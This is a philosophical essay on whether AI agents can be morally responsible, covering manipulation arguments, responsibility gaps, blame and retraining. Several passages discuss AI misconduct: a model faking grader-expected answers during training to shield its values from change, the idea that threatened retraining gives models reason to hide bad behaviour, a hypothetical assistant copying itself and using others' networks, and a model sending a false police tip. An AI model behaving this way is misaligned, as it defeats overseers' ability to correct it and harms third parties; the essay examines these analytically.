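In a 2023 thesis, Gudmunsen argued that designed systems generally lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, though some kinds of design might avoid this problem, and that letting artificial agents evolve was more promising. Gudmunsen's later paper, *Designing responsible agents* (2025), argues against Hakli and Mäkelä that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility. Philosophers have several standard replies to cases like Ernie's, and the paper argues that each leaves room for responsible designed agents, though some constrain the designer much more than others. Applying the replies to language models gives an idea of these constraints.

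The hard-line reply requires the least of a developer, who only has to build in the right capacities if history doesn't matter. McKenna adds that Beth is responsible for what she does but not for the character she acts from. A model might likewise be to blame for sending a false tip but not for being persistent.

Some philosophers think responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. On this view, if manipulators turn a kind woman into a killer who has lost that ability, she is not to blame for killing, but if they turn a killer into a kind man, he deserves praise for his good deeds. This would suit AI developers, since they want models with that ability anyway. But many people will doubt that the converted killer deserves any credit, and they will also doubt that a model deserves credit for being honest if its developers trained it to be.

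Other replies focus on the manipulator. *Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes Robyn Repko Waller's version, in which an agent deserves less blame or praise for an act if somebody else intended that very act and intervened to bring it about. A designer who plans no particular acts therefore does not reduce the agent's responsibility. This principle has strange results for AI. Nobody at Anthropic intended a model to send the Philadelphia police a false tip, so the principle does not reduce the model's blame. If the model refuses to help someone build a bomb, as its developers intended, it deserves less praise. Most of the harm that AI agents do is unintended, so the principle would mainly reduce the credit they get for good behaviour.

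Gideon Yaffe thinks manipulators reduce a person's freedom by tracking how she comes to respond to reasons and stepping in whenever she strays from the course they want. Bad luck could leave her with the same responses, but it would not correct her if she strayed. Developers do much the same as Yaffe's manipulators when they test a model during training and adjust it until it behaves as they want. On Yaffe's view, to make a responsible agent they would have to stop correcting it at some point and let it turn out differently from what they wanted, which would be reckless with a powerful system.

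The usual objection to replies that focus on the manipulator is that an electrical storm might change someone's brain in the way the brainwashers changed Beth's, and that person would seem just as blameless. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, also point out that manipulators could die as soon as they had done their work, leaving nobody to track anything, and their victims would seem no freer.

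If bypassing an agent's capacities is what matters, designers can shape a new model however they like, because it has no capacities to bypass. Once a model can assess its own values, developers who want to change them would have to give it reasons instead of adjusting its weights. They would then be giving up their most dependable way of correcting a model that turned out badly.

Libertarians would also require some undetermined choices, such as Kane's self-forming actions. Sceptics would say that designed agents and humans alike lack moral responsibility.

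### Upbringing or implantation

Training by reward partly resembles both a child's upbringing and Beth's brainwashing. As with a child, what the model learns depends partly on what it already tends to do. But a child can ask why her parents praised her, decide she didn't deserve it, and keep that opinion. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights according to the grader's score, whether or not the model's reasoning agrees with it. In that respect, training is closer to what the dean did to Beth.

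Parents also shape a child's values before she can reason about them, as when they teach a two-year-old not to bite. By the time she can evaluate her upbringing, many of the standards she uses came from it. The important difference from training an AI is probably that her own judgement gradually starts to affect which values she keeps. Some training methods leave a little room for this. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and developers then train it on the rewritten answers. How the model understands the principles therefore affects the values it ends up with, although it has no influence over the principles themselves.

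A model asked whether it endorses its values may well answer yes. For Frankfurt, endorsement is a large part of what makes a motive one's own. For historical compatibilists it proves little, because Beth, in Alfred Mele's example, wholeheartedly endorses the values that brainwashing gave her. A model's ability to resist changes during training would be stronger evidence that its values were its own.

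Suppose a model in training believes one answer is right but can tell that the grader expects another. It reasons that training may make it less honest if it gives its own answer and scores badly, so it gives the expected answer to protect its honesty.

If a model could do this reliably, it would have some influence over which values it had after training, and Hakli and Mäkelä could no longer assume that it had no part in arranging them. But the written reasoning alone would not show that this was happening, since the model might have given the expected answer only because that answer was likely to score well. The plan could also backfire, because a high score would reinforce giving answers the model didn't believe. And the honesty the plan was meant to protect would have come from earlier training, so at most the model would be keeping a value that its developers had given it, which is less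 than what the mercenary did.

### The designer's own responsibility

The designer can still be to blame under any of these replies. Even if Beth is fully responsible for neglecting her friends, the dean is to blame for having her brainwashed and for any neglect he could have foreseen. Likewise, developers who trained a model carelessly would be to blame for doing so, whether or not the model was also to blame.

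A designer may also be in a poor position to blame what it designed. Patrick Todd imagines that God creates a deterministic world, knowing that Ernie will murder Jones. It would be very odd for God then to blame Ernie. Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie isn't blameworthy at all. Matt King replies that this explanation leaves something out, because there seems to be a special problem with God blaming Ernie that wouldn't apply to Jones's family, for example. If King is right, the victims of an AI agent could be entitled to blame it even if the company that trained it was not.

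## Whether AI leaves harms for which nobody is responsible

If a company trained its AI agent with care and the agent is exempt from blame, a victim who is entitled to blame someone may find nobody who deserves it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. They have argued for two decades about whether AI produces such gaps, partly because they have different cases in mind.

### The deleted records

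Suppose an accounting firm uses an AI agent to free up space on its shared drive. The agent finds two folders that seem to hold the same records for a client, a bakery, and proposes to delete one as a duplicate. A bookkeeper approves the plan. But one folder is only a shortcut to the other, and the agent deletes the real one. The bakery finds out four months later, when a tax inspector asks for its records. The firm keeps backups for only ninety days, so it can't restore the folder.

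In a version of the story where the people involved are careless, the developer never tested the agent on drives with shortcuts, although its staff had warned that the agent might confuse shortcuts with folders. The firm let the agent delete files permanently, when it could have had them moved to a holding area for a year. The bookkeeper approved the plan without reading it.

In a version of the case where the people involved were careful, the developer tried the agent on 5,000 clean-up tasks, many of them with shortcuts, and it never deleted the wrong thing. The firm ran it for two months on copies of old files before giving it access to real ones, and kept backups for as long as other firms do. The bookkeeper opened both folders and saw the same files in each, as anyone would have. Only the agent read the drive's technical listing, which marked one folder as a shortcut. A human assistant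 who saw that mark, knew what it meant and deleted the other folder anyway would be to blame.

### Matthias's argument

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. For some of the harm that a learning system does, its developers and users have too little control and foresight to be to blame.
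3. The system itself is not a fitting target of blame.
4. Some of this harm nevertheless calls for blame.
5. So some harms call for blame although nobody is to blame for them.

According to Matthias, the manufacturer of an ordinary machine hands control to the user by specifying, in a manual or by common understanding, how the machine will behave. A user who burns down his house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Control can't be handed over this way when a machine keeps learning while in use, because nobody can specify in advance what it will do. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that records how hard it was to cross each kind of terrain, uses the records to choose a route, and falls into a hole. Its operator didn't command it to go there. Its programmer can say that the method was sound and that the decision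 depended on experience the vehicle gathered on Mars.

In another of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but not that the lift will arrive promptly on a particular morning. The lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works rather than defects that a better programmer would have removed.

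Language models fit this description only in part. Their weights normally stay fixed during use, so a developer can at least test the same model that customers will run, which the maker of a continually learning lift can't do. But Matthias also points out that nobody can work out a neural network's behaviour by inspecting its weights, and this is still largely true. Agents add further sources of unpredictability. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists the system prompt, the user's prompt, the model's own output, and the responses from tools and other agents, and concludes that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control. That is surely right, but nobody has complete control of a dog or a lorry either, so the argument needs the stronger claim that people have too little control over agents to be to blame for what they do.

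### Sparrow's autonomous weapons

Robert Sparrow's "Killer Robots" (2007) applied the argument to war. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have made it clear that they want to surrender, and Sparrow asks who is responsible for this war crime. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, set out how he rules out each candidate:

- **The programmer** could neither control nor predict the decision, because the weapon learns from its experience and surroundings as well as from its original programming.
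- **The commander** sent the weapon out, but a commander's orders no longer determine which targets it selects.
- **The machine** would need inner states as complex as ours, and would have to express them in a way that made the same moral demands on us as another person does.

Sparrow adds that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to make it hard to hold their officers responsible for everything they do, but not enough to be responsible themselves.

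*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, uses the same comparison against him. If an officer arms a child who then kills civilians, most of us would hold the officer responsible, even though he could not control the child once the shooting began. According to the chapter, there is no relevant difference between this officer and a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon. But arming a child is wrong even if the child never fires, so we can blame the officer for that alone. Whether deploying an AI system is wrong depends on the system and on how careful people were with it.

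### Tracing the harm to an earlier choice

Johannes Himmelreich rejects the premise that humans lack control. As Oimann and Tollon explain, he thinks that a commander who can't control whether a weapon does a particular harm can still control the *risk* of that harm. We can then trace blame for the harm back to the commander's earlier choice, as we do with drunk drivers. Tracing works if a person

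1. made an earlier choice that was under their control,
2. could have foreseen that it might lead to harm of this kind,
3. was wrong to make it, given that risk, and
4. thereby brought the harm about.

The chapter's main example is a driver who knows that she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She couldn't know that she would have a seizure that day, but knowing that she might, and what it could lead to, is enough to make her responsible.

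In the careless version of the deleted-records case, the developer and the firm are easy to blame. The developer ignored a warning about exactly this kind of mistake, and a holding area would have let the firm recover the folder. The bookkeeper was wrong to approve the plan without reading it, but reading it would have changed nothing, since the two folders looked identical. She is to blame for being careless, but probably not for the loss.

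Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, gives a similar case in which an engineer sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. It would be absurd to excuse her because she couldn't predict the vehicle's exact movements. Königs concludes that gaps can arise only where nobody was negligent, reckless or malicious. He doesn't deny that such gaps exist, but he asks those who believe in them what sort of behaviour would be blameless if it led to harm by an autonomous system but blameworthy if it led to the same harm by a conventional machine.

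One plausible answer is that an AI agent's mistakes can't be found by reading its code. If an ordinary clean-up program had deleted the bakery's folder because it treated shortcuts as copies, the mistake would have been in a line of its code, and a programmer who missed that line in review might well be to blame. An AI agent has no such line, so a developer can only test it, and one who has tested it thoroughly has done what can reasonably be done. Königs could reply that choosing a system nobody can inspect may itself be careless. It may be, but only if the job called for something more transparent.

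### How much the developer could foresee

In the careful version, the developer couldn't have foreseen that the agent would delete this folder. It could have foreseen deletions of this kind. Even if an agent makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, its true error rate could, at the usual 95% confidence level, be as high as about 3/*n*. After 5,000 tests, that is 0.06%. If 10,000 firms each run one clean-up a week, they run 520,000 a year, and an error rate of 0.06% would mean about 312 wrong deletions. (The real rate might be far lower, or higher if firms' drives are messier than the test drives.)

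Matthias thinks statistics like these can't answer the question of responsibility, because they don't guarantee that a machine will make no errors. But tracing doesn't require the epileptic driver to know when her seizure would happen. If the developer released the agent knowing that a few hundred businesses a year might lose records, it had the relevant kind of foresight and control, and Himmelreich is right to that extent.

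It does not follow that the developer is to blame. Tracing also requires that the earlier choice was wrong, and it may not have been. If human clerks doing the same work would have lost more folders, releasing the agent was probably reasonable. The handbook chapter appears to disagree, since it holds that people who knowingly take a risk are responsible for what comes of it. The epileptic driver doesn't establish this, though, because she plausibly should not have been driving. Suppose instead that she had gone ten years without a seizure and her doctor had cleared her to drive. She would still be taking a known risk, but few people would blame her for the cyclist's injuries. (The chapter itself allows that a gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm.)

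So tracing lets us blame someone in the careless version but not in the careful one, because none of the choices in the careful version was wrong. Together those choices destroyed the bakery's records, but permissible choices don't amount to a wrong one, however many there are.

### Accidents and gaps

*Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) describes a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility our considered intuitions demand and how much the leading theories let us assign. A harm for which nobody is to blame therefore doesn't always leave a gap. When a storm destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution, the owner may want someone to blame, but nobody thinks that someone must be responsible. There can also be a gap when somebody is partly responsible, if they are less responsible than our intuitions demand.

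Himmelreich's definition, which Da Silva quotes, is more exact. A gap exists if and only if a system that is barely an agent does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who did the same thing would be responsible. By this test, the careful version contains a gap, since a human assistant who ignored the shortcut mark would be to blame. Königs objects that the comparison is underspecified, because a human might do the same thing with or without an excuse. For example, an assistant who had never been told what the mark meant would not be to blame. So we need to know what the agent had registered before we can tell a gap from an accident. If nothing in its processing distinguished the shortcut from a folder, the right comparison is with the assistant who didn't know, and the loss looks much more like bad luck.

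### Many people and bad procedures

*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that AI raises no new problem of responsibility. On its account, the supposed gap reduces either to the "problem of many hands", where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible for what, or to questions about whether a group can be responsible as a group. A standard example of many hands is the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge in 1987, which killed nearly 200 people. A crew member was asleep when he should have closed the bow doors, nobody checked them, and the ship was designed without a warning light for the captain. Several people were at fault, so the difficulty was working out each person's share of the responsibility rather than finding anyone at fault.

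Group decisions can come closer to a real responsibility gap. Suppose three partners at the accounting firm vote on whether to use the agent. Under the firm's rules, it goes live if a majority thinks the tests are adequate, a majority thinks the backups are adequate, and a majority thinks the staff are ready.

| | Tests adequate? | Backups adequate? | Staff ready? | Should it go live? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
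| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The agent goes live although all three partners think it shouldn't. If it does damage, each can point to a consistent set of votes against using it. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a proof by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that voting procedures of roughly this kind can avoid both responsibility gaps and "fragmentation" (different people being responsible for different aspects of the outcome) only if one person dictates the result. Few firms would want that. Tracing may still help, since the partners adopted the rule and could have noticed that it might approve something they all opposed.

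A vote about buying a van could go wrong in the same way, which supports the claim that this problem isn't new. But AI responsibility gaps probably don't all reduce to the problem of many hands. Königs rules out the number of people as a factor by imagining one engineer who designs, builds and operates the whole vehicle. Similarly, if one very careful person had built the clean-up agent, deployed it and approved its plan, she would be the only human the bakery could hold responsible, and she would still have done nothing wrong.

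### Whether a gap would matter

Some philosophers accept that AI leaves harms for which nobody is to blame, but don't think this is a serious problem. Huzeyfe Demirtas defends this view in his 2025 paper *AI Responsibility Gap: Not New, Inevitable, Unproblematic*. In *Responsibility for Consequences and the AI Responsibility Gap with Huzeyfe Demirtas*, an episode of their podcast on free will, Cyr and Flummer connect this view with his doubts about whether people are responsible for the consequences of their actions at all.

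Those doubts come from the problem of moral luck. If two people drive equally carelessly and a child runs out in front of only one of them, it seems unfair to blame that driver more, since only luck separates them. A common reply is that the two are equally blameworthy, but the unlucky driver is blameworthy for more things, including the child's death. Demirtas rejects this reply and would abandon the idea that people are responsible for consequences. If he is right, nobody is responsible for the loss of the bakery's records even in the careless version, though the developer is still responsible for ignoring the warning. Nobody would be responsible for harms done with any other tool either, so this gap would be neither new nor a reason to avoid AI.

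Someone can think that responsibility gaps are mostly harmless without holding such a radical view. Sparrow worries that if nobody is responsible for what autonomous weapons do, commanders will have less reason to prevent war crimes, and other writers have the same worry about civilian developers. Königs replies that careless and malicious people stay blameworthy, so they have as much reason as before to take care, and at most, people who were already careful escape blame.

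This is convincing in principle, but less reassuring if nobody can tell who was careful. Standards for testing agents are still unsettled, and a developer whose agent did something unpredictable can easily present a careless choice as a careful one. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents could become so diffuse as to "lose its bite". This is a danger even if somebody is to blame in nearly every case.

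Sparrow's deeper objection is that killing people without anyone being responsible treats them like vermin. Königs answers that an army can show respect in other ways, such as putting up monuments to the dead, and above all by avoiding civilian deaths, which might sometimes mean using autonomous weapons. The handbook chapter similarly points out that a funeral affirms the value of a life without identifying a culprit, and that engineers can often prevent a repetition by repairing the system. These answers seem fair in the case of the bakery, which presumably wants its records back, or compensation, more than it wants someone to blame. They are harder to accept in the case of the surrendering soldiers' families. Whether they are adequate may depend largely on how much weight we should give to the wish to see someone punished.

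Matthias describes a case in which the absence of blame is not a problem. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute radio delay, nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. He doesn't fully explain why we can't treat a vehicle that steers itself the same way. The natural explanation is that the vehicle decided where to go, but this makes blame seem appropriate only to the extent that its deciding resembles a person's.

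### Kiener's abundance of responsibility

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI leaves us with too many responsible people, meaning people who are answerable for a harm rather than to blame for it. On his view, a person is *strictly* answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong.

Kiener borrows an example from Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. We would think the driver callous if he shrugged and said that the accident had nothing to do with him. The child's parents may ask what happened and whether he took care, and he owes them a reply, even if it is only that he did his best and it wasn't enough. Kiener explains this with John Gardner's idea that when we fail to do what a reason requires, it remains as a reason to do the next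 best thing. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today, for example, has reason to take them tomorrow. The driver failed to keep the child safe, and part of the next best thing is to answer to the family.

This notion of answerability is broader than Shoemaker's, which requires the act to reflect the person's judgement. Shoemaker explicitly denies that the lorry driver is answerable.

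Kiener then applies his condition to people who cause harm together. Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well. Neither change alone would have caused a crash, but together they do. Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, because answerability doesn't come in degrees. One may still have a stronger reason to come forward. If Carol had instead written only a faulty backup system that never switched on, she would not be answerable, for much the same reason that Black isn't responsible for what Jones does in Frankfurt's example.

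In the careful version of the deleted-records case, the developer's engineers and testers, the partners who deployed the agent and the bookkeeper who approved the plan all contributed to the loss and had some duty to protect clients' files. The bakery can therefore ask any of them for an account of what happened. This seems right for the bookkeeper, who would behave badly if she refused to discuss it. It is less clear for a tester who worked on the agent a year earlier and has never heard of the firm.

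Kiener accepts that abundance creates a problem when hundreds of people are answerable for a harm. Holding them all to account isn't feasible, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that somebody can solve this by *taking* responsibility. If a partner tells the bakery that she will answer for the loss, the bakery can hold her to that without treating her unfairly. Decent firms already do this. However, the solution relies on volunteers, and those with the most to explain may be the last to come forward.

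It also doesn't provide anyone to blame. Daniel Tigard, too, thinks that giving reasons and other practices can resolve some apparent gaps in accountability, but Da Silva replies that one form of responsibility can't always substitute for another. Even after a full explanation of how the agent confused the folders, the bakery might be just as sure that someone ought to make amends. Kiener answers that once people reliably account for the harm they contribute to, it is unclear what else we would need blame for, unless their answers reveal a fault. So he is best understood as denying that the careful version calls for blame, which brings him closer to Königs than the contrast between a gap and an abundance suggests.

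### Proposals to replace the concept

Some philosophers would rather abandon or revise the idea of a responsibility gap because it covers such different problems. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call the idea incoherent and say it distracts from "control gaps", which arise when an agent's causal control differs from the moral control it ought to have, or at least imitate. The clean-up agent could permanently destroy a client's records, but it may have had no reliable ability to give the client's interests any weight. That mismatch would have existed even if the agent had happened to pick the right folder.

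*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes to split it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". On a natural reading of these terms, the bakery faces an epistemic gap if it can't find out whether the developer's tests were any good. There is a control misalignment if someone or something had the power to delete files but shouldn't have. Better records would help with the epistemic gap, and narrower permissions would help with the misalignment.

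This is a more practical way to think about risk, and a firm deciding what to let an agent do would learn more from it than from further argument about responsibility gaps. But it doesn't answer the original question. In the careful version, the bakery might have all the developer's test results, and everyone might agree that people should limit what agents can delete from now on. The bakery could still ask whether anyone was to blame for what had already happened.

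### How the answer depends on the theory of responsibility

Oimann and Tollon trace much of the disagreement about responsibility gaps to an older one, over whether people are responsible because of capacities they have or because others hold them responsible. Among the seven writers they examine, those who believe in gaps all base responsibility on capacities such as control. They found nobody who believes in gaps and also thinks that our practices determine who is responsible. This makes sense, because on that view a society can close a gap by changing its practices. But blaming a careful bookkeeper would not make her blameworthy, just as hanging pigs did not make them guilty.

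On capacity-based views, the case for a responsibility gap depends heavily on the premise that the system itself isn't a fitting target of blame, which Matthias hardly defends. A compatibilist can reject this premise if they think the agent responds well enough to moral reasons and the mechanism behind its action is its own. Suppose the agent's internal activity showed that it had recognised the shortcut and the danger to the client's records, but it deleted the folder anyway to finish its task. On this view, the agent would be to blame, so there would be no gap even if every human had been careful. Any humans who had been careless would also be to blame.

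Even if the agent is a responsible being, however, there may be no culprit. If it failed to recognise the shortcut, it might have the same excuse as an assistant who didn't know what the mark meant. Nobody would then be to blame, but it also wouldn't seem that anyone should be.

A compatibilist who exempts the agent, because it has no feelings, no commitments or no mechanism of its own, must look for fault among the humans. There is plenty in the careless version of the case but none in the careful version, where the compatibilist has to accept that nobody is at fault for a deletion that would have been blameworthy in a person. Altehenger and colleagues, who defend only attributability, might take a middle position, on which the bakery could rightly think badly of the agent but would still have nobody to hold to account. Most libertarians would also exempt current agents, so in the careful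 version they too would be left with a harm for which nobody is responsible.

Responsibility sceptics think that nobody deserves blame in the basic sense, even in the careless version of the case. Königs counts an absence of responsibility as a responsibility gap only if it results from the system's autonomy. The sceptics' view doesn't meet that condition, because they would say the same if the bookkeeper had deleted the folder herself. They can still ask the developer and the firm to protect other clients and reconcile with the bakery.

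## What blaming or sanctioning a model could achieve

Suppose everyone who handled the bakery's records was careful, and the AI agent that deleted them doesn't deserve blame. The bakery could still have a reason to blame the agent if doing so made it or similar agents less likely to delete the wrong folder in the future. Some compatibilists think such effects are what justify blame among people too. If they are right, whether blaming a model is justified depends largely on whether blame would improve it, which researchers can partly test.

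### Blame as a way of improving agents

Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart defended an early version of this idea, now known as the moral influence theory, which justifies praise and blame by how they tend to improve people's behaviour. The theory seems to imply that anything blame can influence is responsible. C. A. Campbell objected in 1951 that punishing a dog for stealing its master's lunch may well improve the dog's behaviour, although hardly anyone thinks the dog is morally responsible. A low training score likewise changes what a model does, whether or not the model understands anything about right and wrong.

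Manuel Vargas's *Building Better Beings* (2013) offers a narrower justification, on which blame should cultivate the ability to recognise moral considerations and act on them, not merely produce good behaviour. Children often start by following a rule to avoid disapproval, and later follow it when nobody is watching. A dog can't make that change because it can't grasp why taking the food was wrong. Vargas also justifies the system of praise and blame as a whole by its effects, so it can be right to blame a dying man for an old crime even though he has no time left to improve. Jefferson's *Instrumentalism about moral responsibility revisited* ties responsibility more closely to blame. On her account, responsible agents are those who can develop and maintain moral agency through being held responsible.

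McGeer (2018), in *Scaffolding Agency*, explains how blame might improve an agent's capacity to respond to moral reasons. She compares this capacity to a skill, which comes in degrees, fades without practice and needs feedback from other people. If a woman breaks a promise and her friend blames her, she may admit that she ignored a good reason, feel sorry and try to do better, and the friend may then forgive her. She may also answer that she did nothing wrong, and the two then have to work out what they owe each other. Either way, at least one of them may get better at recognising moral reasons. On her account, an agent only has to be susceptible to this kind of support to be responsible.

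None of this requires an undetermined will. On McGeer's account, people who say "you could have done otherwise" are telling someone that she has the ability to do better and urging her to use it, rather than making a claim about whether the past left another choice open. The account doesn't need basic desert either. McGeer keeps the word "deserve", but uses it to ask whether people who have this skill deserve the feedback that sustains it.

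McGeer also argues that other compatibilists have trouble explaining why anyone deserves blame. A fragile glass sometimes survives a fall by chance. If someone who can respond to reasons fails to do so once, also by chance, condemning the person seems odd. The problem is even clearer for a model that leaves a police form blank with most random seeds but invents a sighting with a few. She could say that blaming the model for a bad run makes sense if the blame helps it do better on later runs.

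Blaming a present model is unlikely to improve it, because models seldom keep what they learn from a complaint after the conversation ends. Developers may train a later model on users' complaints, but that improvement depends on the developers' decision to do so. Models that agree too readily with their users also can't do their part in a moral disagreement, which includes showing critics when they are mistaken.

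A blog post by timfduffy, *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, is more optimistic. It argues that models already take ethical considerations into account and would probably act on their values more consistently if people told them that they were moral agents, but it gives no experimental evidence for this prediction. The post opposes using reward and punishment because these motivate a model only as long as people can control it. That is a good reason to want models to care about behaving well, but it doesn't show that blaming them would make them care.

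### Blaming a machine that cannot suffer

*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient by the philosopher Zac Cogley, defends something close to punishment. Cogley considers future military robots that can tell soldiers from civilians and decide for themselves when to attack. No fixed set of rules could cover everything people do in a war, so these robots would have to learn from experience, and they would sometimes make mistakes. People often discover their moral mistakes because somebody criticises them, so Cogley concludes that engineers should build robots that can understand criticism and respond to it.

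The robots would need what Cogley calls "machine guilt". This means they could represent that an act was wrong and how serious it was, and these representations would change how they evaluate similar acts in future. Cogley assumes that the robots would feel no pain and would have moral abilities only in their own line of work. Similarly, AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, could not play chess.

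Cogley's main example is Sparrow's case of a robot that bombs surrendering soldiers, to which he adds that the robot knew of a recent case in which enemy troops had faked a surrender. He thinks people deserve blame when blaming them can serve its purposes, two of which are to mark an act as wrong and to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge this. On this view, a robot that could admit the bombing was wrong and revise its judgement would deserve blame. The argument is stronger for acknowledgement than for marking the act as wrong. People who deny that robots can be responsible will say that the bombing was a malfunction, so Cogley can't assume that it was a wrongful act.

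Sparrow thinks frustrating a robot's goals would not be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that would trouble us if it were innocent. Cogley accepts that punishment may have to involve harm by definition, so he writes "punishment*" for the same treatment without the harm, such as destroying or disabling a robot to express condemnation. He then asks why we want punishment to hurt. If people need the pain of guilt to learn, punishment* of a robot that learns without pain has the same benefit and is morally less objectionable. If we just enjoy hurting wrongdoers, we should worry about how we punish people.

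Someone could also take no pleasure in a murderer's suffering and still think he deserves it. For such a person, punishment* leaves out what matters most. Cogley's argument therefore works best for people who want punishment to have good effects, but a robot learns nothing from being destroyed, which is a problem for them too. He asks why engineers shouldn't build robots that correct themselves as soon as someone tells them they did wrong, and he accepts that these robots might never need punishment*. He still thinks punishing* them could show an enemy that we take their soldiers' deaths seriously. But the soldiers' families might find it insulting to watch an army ceremonially destroy a machine that felt nothing and that someone could have corrected by telling it that it did wrong.

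### The retribution gap

Victims may want more than a correction. In *Robots, law and the retribution gap*, Danaher (2016) cites experiments suggesting that people mostly punish according to what they think the offender deserves, even when they say they favour deterrence. As robots do more without human control, they will cause more harm, and people will look for a culprit. Danaher doubts that robots have the mental capacities that culpability requires. Their makers will often not have intended the harm or been reckless or grossly negligent, and he thinks ordinary negligence does not justify retribution. Even if the makers share some blame, each member of a large team may deserve far too little punishment to match the harm.

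This leaves a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but there is nobody it would be right to punish. Compensation is easier, since the law can make companies pay regardless of fault, or the money can come from an insurance fund. The bakery could get its money back and still want someone punished.

A strict retributivist could reply that nothing has gone wrong, because no guilty person is escaping punishment. Danaher agrees, but he expects people's frustrated wish to punish someone to have consequences. They may blame an engineer who doesn't deserve it, or lose confidence in courts that never punish anyone for what robots do. He also sees an opportunity for people who want criminal justice to aim at reducing harm instead of giving offenders what they deserve.

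Cogley thinks people might be satisfied with punishing a robot, because they readily treat machines as agents. Danaher is more doubtful, noting that after the 2008 financial crisis the public wanted to see individual bankers punished, not just their companies. He thinks people who were satisfied with punishing a robot would be tricking themselves. Manufacturers could also exploit this by making robots more humanoid, so that people blamed the robots instead of them. Anyone who judges blame by its effects has to count this as a drawback, since manufacturers who expected their robots to take the blame might be less careful.

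### Punishment, treatment or repair

Giving one of a model's attempts a low score, which engineers sometimes call "punishing" the model, is not much like punishing a person. A driver who gets a speeding fine dislikes paying it, remembers it and decides to slow down. A model in training doesn't need to know that anyone scored it, and it makes no decision to improve.

The philosopher Herbert Morris worried that if we justify punishment by its power to reform offenders, we could just as well give a violent man a pill that instantly made him averse to violence. McGeer can answer that a pill bypasses the exchange of reasons through which blame works. But training by reward mostly bypasses that exchange too. So if that is why the pill doesn't count as holding the man responsible, retraining usually doesn't count as holding a model responsible, however well it works. Constitutional AI comes somewhat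 closer to moral education, because the model's own criticisms influence what it learns.

Doctors are supposed to treat patients for the patients' own good, and normally need their consent. Retraining could be a kind of treatment if models had interests and the retraining served those interests. But after the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic said it aimed to stop its models from taking unintended actions on other people's websites. Unless models turn out to have interests, "repair" seems the best word for such retraining.

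Whether we call retraining punishment or repair matters in practice. Punishment requires proof of guilt and should be proportionate to the offense, but a company can repair a model after a trivial mistake, or before it has made any. Retraining also affects every future copy of the model, including those that would have behaved well anyway. As punishment, this would be like jailing a whole family for one member's crime, whereas repair is more like recalling every car of a type with faulty brakes.

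The *threat* of retraining could work more like punishment. A model that knew about it and wanted to keep its present values would have a reason to behave well. But it would also have a reason to hide bad behaviour, so the threat could make problems harder to find.

### Which entity to hold responsible

Blame can't improve an agent that no longer exists. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself. They consult another company's model, and a group of small agents examines nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's. The small agents shut down months ago. According to the logs, something that called itself a version of the assistant approved one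 of the connections, but nobody admits to having run it. It is also unclear whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen.

Much of this could happen already. The run that produced the Philadelphia tip had presumably ended long before the police learned of it. If a detective had then complained to Claude Haiku 4.5 in a new conversation, that copy would have had no memory of the form.

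Arbel and colleagues distinguish two ways of identifying AI agents. "Thin" identification traces each action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with stable and coherent goals. They think the law will need both, because developers and users often can't predict or monitor what their agents do. They argue for sanctioning AI agents directly on practical grounds, without assuming that the agents are conscious. Suppose a harmful act would advance an agent's goals by *B*, but has a probability *p* of leading to a sanction that sets those goals back by *L*. A competent agent should hold back when *pL* > *B*.

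The agent must still have something to lose when the sanction arrives. For a copy whose only goal is to finish a task within the hour, *L* is zero for any sanction that comes three months later, however large. Arbel and colleagues would solve this with a new kind of company that AIs run and humans own. It would hold the money and computing power that its AIs need, so a fine would set back their goals. This might deter AIs with long-term goals, but the law would hold the company responsible, as the lasting agent, rather than any particular copy.

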